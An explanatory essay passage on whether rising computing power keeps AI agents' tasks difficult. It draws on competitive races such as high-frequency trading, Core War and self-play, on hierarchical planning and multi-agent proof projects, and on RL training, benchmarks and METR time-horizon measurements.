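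Even where the Red Queen effect applies, only relative standing stays the same. A modern predator might run much faster than its ancestors and still catch no more prey.

### A contest of random numbers

In the simplest model of a contest, an agent with computing budget C1 beats a rival with budget C2 with probability C1/(C1 + C2). This formula describes the random-number contest that Jones compared with Hex, in which each agent draws as many numbers between 0 and 1 as its budget allows and the highest number wins. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so an agent's chance of winning is its share of the draws.

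Suppose two agents draw random numbers and the highest number wins. An agent that draws two numbers while its rival draws one wins two times in three. If both get ten times the computing, they draw 20 and 10 numbers, and the stronger agent still wins two times in three.

Both agents have improved, though. The highest of n numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the stronger agent's average best number rises from 0.67 to 0.95. Suppose each number is the quality of a plan, and 1 is a perfect plan. The agent's optimality gap in plan quality then shrinks from 0.33 to 0.05. But a perfectly rational agent would find the perfect plan and win every time, so the gap in contests won stays at one third however much computing both sides get.

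The model also suggests how much computing rivals will buy. Suppose two shops compete for a catering contract worth £10,000. If one spends £2,500 on computing, the other gains most by spending £2,500 too, so neither has a reason to change. This is true at any price of computing. If the price falls to a tenth, each shop buys ten times as much for the same £2,500 and still has an even chance of winning. They would be better off spending £10 each, but then either could raise its chance to 91% by spending £100.

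The odds vary between games. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros's ratings imply that a player with twice its rival's training computation wins about 59% of the points, rather than 67%. But multiplying both players' training computation by ten still leaves the odds between them unchanged, as long as neither is close to perfect play.

### The race for speed in financial markets

Financial firms have been running a similar race for two decades, although they compete on reaction speed, which depends on cables and hardware as well as computing. They trade a contract tied to the S&P 500 index of American shares in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same index in New York. When the price jumps in one city, offers in the other are briefly out of date, and the first firm to react can profit from them.

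Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that the typical opportunity to make one particular trade lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011. Its profitability stayed constant, according to a summary of their work by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. They estimated that the trade was worth about $75 million a year.

One company spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Light takes about 8, so the fastest firms were almost as fast as physics allows. They kept competing on speed because the exchanges handle orders one at a time, so one firm's order is always ahead of the others.

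Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races at the London Stock Exchange. They used records of failed orders to identify the losers as well as the winners. There were about 537 races a day in each of the largest companies' shares, and the winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume. They estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

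Six firms won 82% of the London races. They accepted about 80% of the offers traded in races but had made only 42% of them, so on balance they profited from firms outside the group. The gap between fast and slow traders is even clearer in dark pools, private markets that do not display their orders. Fast traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of the trades made there at out-of-date prices, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026).

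Investors outside the race help pay for it. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would reduce a standard measure of trading costs by 17%. But they also note that the overall move to electronic trading made trading cheaper, so outsiders can fall further behind the fastest firms and still be better off than before.

The reward that rivals compete for can shrink. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) found that cryptocurrency traders had become much faster at exploiting one kind of price difference, while their profit each time had fallen.

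Changing the rules can also end a race. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. Being a millionth of a second faster would then rarely matter. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines another solution, in which traders pay for priority instead of spending money on speed.

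### Programs that evolve against each other

Trading firms race to improve one narrow ability. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a race can make programs better in general. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called *warriors* share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. A warrior can, for example, overwrite its opponents' instructions or copy itself throughout the memory.

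The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write warriors and then modify them repeatedly, keeping the most successful versions. They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 fixed opponents written by people. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96% of the human-written warriors, but a single specialist beat or tied with only 28% on average.

They then ran races from 96 starting points. In each round, they evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of the earlier rounds, and added the winner to the list of opponents. To measure general ability, they also tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. Later champions beat or tied a growing share of them, and one evolved warrior reached about 85%.

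A player can keep beating the latest rival without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats the previous choice each time. Core War has similar cycles, which a model that gives each player a single strength score can't represent. The number of cycles fell by 77% when new warriors trained against all previous champions instead of only the latest one.

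Champions from separate races also came to perform more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak, and on the fitted trend it would take exponentially many rounds to complete. The race was also one-sided, because older champions could not adapt.

### Self-play

AI developers often build a Red Queen race on purpose. In *self-play*, a learner trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Kumar and colleagues trace the method from early checkers and backgammon programs to those that mastered Go and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

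In self-play, the learner plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is always an even match and the task gets harder as fast as the learner improves. A beginner who only faces a perfect player loses every game and gets little indication of which moves were better than others, while one who only faces random moves soon wins every game and has little left to learn.

The learner therefore wins about half its games throughout training, so its win rate doesn't show its progress. Jones had to test the Hex players against other opponents to see that they had gone from random moves to nearly perfect play. The competition also stops getting harder once the learner plays perfectly, because its copy can't play any better.

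A system that trains against copies of itself may never face some kinds of difficulty. KataGo became superhuman at Go mainly through self-play, but those games did not train it to avoid the ring of stones that later defeated it.

### Attack and defence in software

AI has made it cheaper for defenders to find software flaws to repair and for attackers to find flaws to exploit. *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that forthcoming research by the security company VulnCheck would show that discoveries of flaws had doubled in a year. The flaws that AI finds are often serious. An analysis by Google found that they are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, according to *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026).

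Defenders seemed to benefit more at first. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws discovered by AI. But a low percentage can still mean many attacks if the number of discoveries keeps growing.

Defenders also have less and less time to fix flaws. In September, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about a programmer whose AI agents had used a rough idea of a flaw to find it before a fix was public (Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). In October, flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, led some operators in Europe and elsewhere to take their sites offline, EconoTimes reported.

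The contest model leaves out work that computing does not speed up, so it misses how equal gains in computing can change which side wins. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw after its patch comes out, and a hospital needs 10 days to test and install the patch. The hospital has 20 days to spare. If AI makes both the attackers and the software's developers ten times faster, the attackers need only 3 days. The hospital still needs 10, so the attackers have a week to strike.

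This race could also end. If a program never changed, defenders might eventually fix every flaw in it, and attackers would then gain nothing from more computing. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* asks whether the surge in discovered flaws will eventually make software safer. The answer depends partly on whether developers add new flaws faster than defenders remove old ones.

### When does a rival keep computing scarce?

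The Red Queen effect explains why difficulty would keep pace with capacity, which the reply to the convergence argument had not explained. When an agent's result depends on how its computing compares with a rival's, equal growth on both sides does not improve that result.

A task like the tour of South Korea's bars has no rivals, so nothing cancels the gain from a faster computer. Many jobs include both tasks with rivals and tasks without them. A shop's manager competes with other shops for customers, but a better forecast of how much bread will go stale saves money whatever the other shops do.

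Growth in computing cancels out between rivals only if it is equal. If one of two evenly matched agents gets ten times as much computing and the other's stays the same, the first agent's chance of winning rises from 50% to 91%. With a hundred times as much, it rises to 99%.

In some contests, more computing eventually stops giving either rival an advantage. Two checkers players who both follow a perfect strategy will draw every game, and more computing can't help either of them win. Traders, by contrast, can always compete to be slightly faster than one another.

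Agents can also cooperate. Vermeij and Roopnarine point out that species that help one another can increase the resources available to all of them. If two shops share a delivery van, a better route saves money for both, whichever manager finds it.

In a race, an agent that keeps a fixed aspiration level also loses more often as its rivals improve. Suppose an agent in the random-number contest stops as soon as it draws a number above 0.9. It wins 95% of the time against a rival that draws one number, but only about 10% of the time against a rival that draws a hundred. To keep winning, it has to raise its aspiration level whenever its rivals improve, or stop using one and search for as long as its computing budget allows.

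### People outside the race

Suppose a person joins the random-number contest but can draw only one number, however cheap computing gets. The table shows what happens as two AI agents, A and B, get more draws.

| Numbers A and B draw | A beats B | A beats the person | B beats the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 95% | 91% |
| 200 and 100 | 67% | 99.5% | 99% |

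A race can keep each AI system bounded relative to its rivals while all of them get further ahead of people who are not in the race. Comparing the systems only with each other would show no change. In Core War, a small example, the human-written programs stayed the same while the evolved ones kept getting better at beating them.

People are not limited to one draw, because they can use AI systems themselves. A shopkeeper with an AI manager can still compete as long as the shopkeeper can tell whether its advice is good, which gets harder as the manager improves. AI systems also can't outperform people at tasks that people already do perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, where a person who knows the game can tie with any computer.

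## How far can abstraction and hierarchical planning tame complexity?

An AI manager opening a second shop can divide the project into stages and plan each one separately, which takes far less computation than comparing complete plans. It can sign a lease, for example, before choosing the shelf labels.

Suppose the project takes 12 steps, with three choices at each step. There are 3^12, or 531,441, complete plans. If the project divides into four independent stages of three steps, each stage has only 27 possible plans, so the manager compares 4 × 27 = 108. With stages of this length, the number of plans to compare grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially, so a 24-step project has about 282 billion complete plans but only 216 stage plans.

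### When the stages interact

This saving depends on the stages barely affecting one another. Suppose each stage can leave the next in any of three situations, such as having a small, medium or large building to work with. The manager then has to plan each later stage three times, so it considers 27 plans for the first stage and 81 for each of the three later ones, or 270 in total. If every different plan for a stage left the next one in a different situation, the manager would again have to follow all 531,441 complete plans.

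A manager that ignores how its choices interact needs less computation but may choose badly. The cheapest building might save £2,000 in rent but need £5,000 of extra wiring for the bread ovens, so a manager that picks the cheapest option at each stage would end up £3,000 worse off.

Weak interactions between stages do only limited harm. If they change any plan's profit by at most £500, planning the stages separately costs at most £1,000. The manager finds the plan that would be best without interactions, and at worst the interactions lower that plan's profit by £500 and raise a rival plan's by £500.

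### The two watchmakers

In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, later a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the elements within each part interact strongly while the parts interact weakly with each other. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions inside them. Temperatures even out within each room in hours but take days to even out across the building. Anyone predicting a room's temperature for the next hour can ignore the other rooms, and anyone predicting it for the next week needs only their average temperatures.

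The essay also contains a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch. He must complete 111 assemblies per watch, but when he answers the phone, he loses only the one he is working on.

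Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time either man adds a part. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts without a call about 43 times in a million attempts (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043), while Hora completes about nine out of ten of his assemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Counting every part each man has to add, including repeats, gives a ratio nearer 2,000.

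Simon concluded that complex things evolve much faster if they can build on stable intermediate forms, so most of the complex systems around us should be nearly decomposable. If so, the world may be easier to plan in than its size suggests. But Simon admitted that people might fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack this structure.

### How much search does a hierarchy save?

The computer scientist Richard Korf analysed the savings from abstraction in *Planning as Search* (1987). For example, if a country has a million street corners and a thousand motorway junctions, a program that looks for a route corner by corner may have to examine most of the million corners. It could instead search about 1,000 corners to find the nearest junction, up to 1,000 junctions for the motorway route, and another 1,000 corners at the far end, or about 3,000 places in all.

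In Korf's analysis, one level of abstraction reduces the search from n places to roughly √n, and a full hierarchy reduces it to roughly the logarithm of n. If each level of the map has a tenth as many places as the one below, the program needs to examine little more than a hundred places. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so its logarithm grows only linearly, and a plan twice as long takes about twice the work.

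These savings depend on the route from the upper map being usable on the actual roads. If a bridge is closed, the program has to plan again. A motorway route can also be much longer than a back road, and a program that considers only routes through junctions will never find the back road.

Reinforcement-learning researchers face the same trade-off with *options*, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). An option defines a behaviour, such as walking to the door, by specifying where the agent can start it, how to act while it runs, and when to stop. An agent can plan with a few options instead of hundreds of single movements.

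In one of their examples, an agent crosses a simulated landscape using options that each lead to a particular landmark. If the agent completes every option it starts, its best route takes 600 steps. If it drops an option as soon as another looks better, it cuts the corners and takes 474. An agent can also add every individual movement to its list of options, which makes the best possible route available again but brings back the enormous search.

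The best plan that a hierarchy allows may therefore fall short of the best plan overall. Suppose the shop makes a profit of £40,000 a year, the best plan within the manager's hierarchy would make £50,000, and the best plan overall would make £55,000. More computing could raise the profit to £50,000, but the last £5,000 would require a better hierarchy.

### Simplifying because thinking is expensive

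Where do hierarchies come from? Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded rationality, abstraction and hierarchical decision-making*, show how they can arise from the cost of processing information. Their agent maximizes

expected utility − (1/β) × information

where information is the number of bits about the situation that the agent's choice depends on, and β rises as processing gets cheaper.

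Suppose a manager has to choose the evening discount for four equally common products, two breads and two dairy. A separate discount for each product earns £10 but requires the manager to tell all four apart, which takes two bits of information. One discount for bread and another for dairy earns £8 and takes one bit. A single discount for everything earns £5 and takes none. If each bit costs less than £2, separate discounts are best. Between £2 and £3, the manager should distinguish only bread from dairy, and above £3 the manager should ignore the differences between products.

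Cheaper processing makes this abstraction disappear, as the convergence argument predicts. If the shop grows to 4,000 products, telling them all apart takes about 12 bits, so separate discounts are worthwhile only if a bit costs less than about 18p. So an elevenfold fall in the price of a bit offsets a thousandfold increase in products. But the formula counts only the cost of telling situations apart, not the work of finding the right discount for each.

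Several limited agents can also share a decision. For example, a manager could sort products into bread and dairy and pass each category to a specialist, so that nobody has to process more than one bit of information. *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019) describes how such groups can solve problems that exceed any one member's capacity.

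People seem to simplify in a similar way before they plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022), participants moved through on-screen mazes and reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to be aware of the obstacles that mattered to their route and to overlook the others. Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the simplified picture that gives the best plan after subtracting a penalty for each detail they keep. If the penalty is one point per obstacle, an obstacle that would add five steps to the walk is worth including, but one in a far corner isn't.

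A planner needs some idea of the route to know which obstacles matter. Finding a good simplification can take more computation than it saves, unless the planner can reuse the simplification.

### Paying once for many decisions

*From Grind to Grasp* offers a way to measure how much such preparation helps. The *work-bounded complexity* of a task is the length of the shortest instructions that let a system complete it within a given amount of work. For example, a program that can open a lock with a 20-bit code only by testing codes may need 1,048,576 tests without a hint, but at most 1,024 with a ten-bit hint. If the program can run only 1,024 tests, the task has a work-bounded complexity of ten bits, but with 1,024 times the computing it needs no hint.

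The paper uses *grasp* for the performance a system can reach with a given amount of work and outside information, and *grind* for success that takes a lot of work. Saved results can improve a system's grasp, as they do in chess tablebases and in Hashlife, a method for running the Game of Life that stores blocks of cells together with their futures. When a block appears again, the program looks up its future instead of calculating it again.

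Suppose a table takes 1,000 hours of computing to build and saves two hours each time an agent uses it. The agent recovers the building time after 500 uses. If computing gets ten times faster, the building time and the savings per use both shrink tenfold, so the agent still needs 500 uses. But the table now takes only 100 hours to build, so an agent that previously lacked the time can have one. The table can still go out of date.

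### A proof shared among a thousand agents

AI agents already divide tasks, save notes and work in teams. They need notes partly because a language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. In a long task, an agent usually summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary, losing some detail each time.

Mathematical proofs suit this way of working. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete proof of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of AI agents spent 11 days on it and wrote 13 million lines. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them a shared map of which statements depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove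 next.

A second team then reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without that map or a researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a lead agent that divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in a database. They began with 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof.

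The work divides well because any valid proof of a statement will do. Once the agents agree on a statement's exact wording, they can use it elsewhere without knowing its proof, and Lean rejects faulty proofs. But the agents didn't have to discover which statements to prove, because Andrew Wiles had published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, after mathematicians had tried for more than 350 years to find one.

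The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is a much larger case. About 100 mathematicians wrote its proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, converted the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They worked from a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

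The agents found 34 noteworthy problems in the published work. The most serious was in an argument for one important theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved that theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so later parts of the proof could still rely on it.

Even proofs can be divided among agents only up to a point. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) reports that a separate Chinese project on the same classification produced a network of 30,298 statements with 186,187 dependencies. The longest chain had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and agents had to finish each level before starting the next, an unlimited number of agents could work at most 66 times as fast as one. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster. Agents can avoid some waiting by assuming an earlier statement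 and proving it later, but they lose work if it turns out to be wrong.

### Where the work won't divide

Software can be harder to divide. In early 2026, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. At first each agent could fix a different failed test. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was effectively one giant test, so all 16 found the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

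Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by compiling most of the kernel with an existing compiler and only a random selection of files with the new one. Different agents then found bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so testing each file alone could not find every bug. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones.

*Harder Than the Task* (2026) calls this kind of connection *reciprocal interdependence*. Each activity's output affects the other, so both must keep adjusting. Robots that share a floor are another example. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), each agent planned routes for its own three robots. On two maps, 30% and 32% of the plans that worked for an agent's own robots would have caused a collision with another agent's robot.

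Agents can discuss such conflicts, but discussion also takes computation. According to the formulas in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the number of language-model calls in a debate grows in proportion to the number of agents times the rounds of debate times the steps each agent takes. Five agents who debate a ten-step task for three rounds make about 150 calls, while a single agent makes about ten. *From Grind to Grasp* adds that a group can outperform each of its members and still do more total work than a single system with the same combined resources.

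How agents are organized can matter as much as how many there are. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on 23 research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, and a team of four solved 57%. A system that first explored different ideas and then had a team check the promising answers solved 78%. In the simpler systems, agents tended to settle on one line of reasoning too soon. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a team's organization can limit its performance when computing is plentiful.

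### Larger pieces and finished pieces

Cheaper computing also lets an agent plan in larger pieces, so it can take more interactions into account. The table shows how many plans the manager has to compare when each step has three choices.

| Length of each piece | 12-step project | 120-step project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 108 | 1,080 |
| 6 steps | 1,458 | 14,580 |
| 12 steps | 531,441 | 5,314,410 |
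| 120 steps | – | About 10^57 |

With about 5,000 times as much computation, the manager can find the best overall plan for the 12-step project without dividing it into pieces. On the 120-step project, the same increase only lengthens each piece from three steps to 12, so the manager still misses interactions between distant steps.

Where tasks divide well, hierarchical planning means a project ten times as long needs only ten times the computing. Difficulty then no longer outgrows capacity just because people attempt longer projects, which weakens the reply to the convergence argument. But hierarchy still doesn't produce the maximizer that the convergence argument predicts, because a longer project has more boundaries between pieces, and the agent can lose a little value at each one even if it plans every piece perfectly.

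Each piece also gives the agent a goal it can finish. "Prove this statement" is a *satiable goal*, meaning it can be fully met, after which further effort adds nothing. The second Fermat proof was one-seventh as long as the first, so the first team stopped far from the shortest possible proof. It had no reason to continue, because Lean had accepted every step. By contrast, a manager told to maximize profit can finish opening its second shop, but it then has to decide whether to open a third.

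## Are working AI agents kept at the limit of what they can do?

Rivals can force an agent to keep improving, but most agents work for people who choose their tasks. Those people may give a more capable agent harder work, as the reply to the convergence argument predicts, or they may keep giving it the same work, which gets easier as the agent improves.

### Training on tasks the model sometimes fails

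Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the model passes with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when the model always passes or always fails.

The variance matters because a common training method has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. With five passes in ten attempts, each pass scores +0.5 and each failure −0.5, so training makes the successful approaches more likely. With ten passes or ten failures, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 92% of the time, so most of the computation used on such a task is wasted.

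In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured what developers gain by leaving out tasks that a model always or never solves. Their system keeps drawing mathematics problems until it has a full batch that the model solves on some attempts but not others. Adding this step to their other improvements raised the model's score on a well-known school mathematics contest from 42% to 50%. The number of problems that the model always solved kept rising during training, so it would have learned less and less from a fixed set.

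Developers who train this way have to supply harder tasks as the model improves, whereas self-play supplies them automatically. This training also needs tasks with checkable answers. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research institute Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and warned that other tasks may not have seen the same speed-up. People who use the finished model also don't have to give it tasks that it fails half the time.

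### Tests that wear out

Testers need tasks of middling difficulty for much the same reason. In a standard statistical model of testing, the information a task gives about a test-taker's ability is also proportional to p(1 − p). A task that an AI model solves half the time is about 13 times as informative as one it solves 98% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a test can compare models only while they are "not too good and not too bad", and models soon leave that range.

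OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Those tests can no longer show much improvement. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to an earlier test of computer use, which leaves some room for improvement. Replacement tests are also getting more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 that one set of science questions had cost a hundred thousand dollars.

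Test difficulty keeps pace with capacity because testers want to rank models, just as chess testers use unbalanced openings to separate strong programs. This is little evidence that ordinary work gets harder too. For example, the tax forms an agent fills in for a shop don't change when someone publishes a harder test such as OSWorld 2.0.

### Difficulty in human hours

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the *task time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

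METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's 50% horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

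An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, and isn't even on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

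Horizons have grown quickly. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated the best models' horizon at around 110 minutes. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year.

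The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update added much longer tasks.

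The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

However, multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an agent's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

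### Why reliable work is so much shorter

A horizon at 50% success is of limited use to someone who needs a job done properly nearly every time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate success at other lengths. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so the agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute that a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

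2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. It succeeds half the time at length h, a quarter of the time at 2h and an eighth of the time at 3h.

Setting this formula equal to 0.99 gives a 99% horizon of t = h × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145h, roughly one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of 16-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than 14 minutes.

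Ord revised the model in February 2026, after another analysis of METR's data showed that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives the chance of success as 2^(−(t/h)^k). The original model has k = 1, but the data give a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table compares these three values of k for a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

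| Task length | Original model (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks to about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, which is 50 seconds for the 16-hour agent. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, around 17 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the shorter figure but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

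### What people hand over

The time horizon measures an agent's capacity. To see whether task difficulty keeps pace with it, we also need to know what tasks people give agents. OpenAI has published figures on this for its own researchers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks to agents between January and August. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed without help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

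| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 23% of tasks in the shorter band in March and 35% of tasks in the longer band in October, even though tasks in the longer band were about twice as long. If these figures are right, a researcher would have had to more than double the length of the tasks over those seven months to keep the success rate from rising. Some may have done so. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the agents' improvement could be larger or smaller than it looks.

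Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures like these that METR's horizons are badly misleading. Naam used the leading models' scores on other tests to estimate that their 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours in September. This is 133 times Naam's estimate for tasks inside OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

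But part of the difference may come from how people choose what to delegate. If a researcher used agents only for jobs that had defeated the previous model, the agents could improve every month without their success rate rising. A low success rate at work can mean the agents are weak, or that people keep giving them tasks at the edge of their ability. Hong (2026) supports Naam to some extent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

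Some of the hardest tasks call for judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks are beyond the models' limits, but a lack of computing power may not be the reason, because developers can't easily train a model on work whose success they can't define or can only confirm much later.

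### Falling prices and rising bills

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper very quickly. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had been falling 40-fold a year. Total spending has nevertheless risen. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. They plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

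Economists call it a *rebound effect* when people respond to a cheaper or more efficient technology by using more of it. If the price of an answer falls to a tenth, a shop that buys five times as many halves its bill, while one that buys 20 times as many doubles it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the second outcome in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

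OpenAI's researchers seem to follow the same pattern. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, was close to zero in February 2026, passed $600 by mid-August and reached $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000 a day. Lower prices can't fully explain this increase. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending began rising sharply in late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers spent more because agents could do more for them. OpenAI adds that some of the October increase may come from switching to more expensive models.

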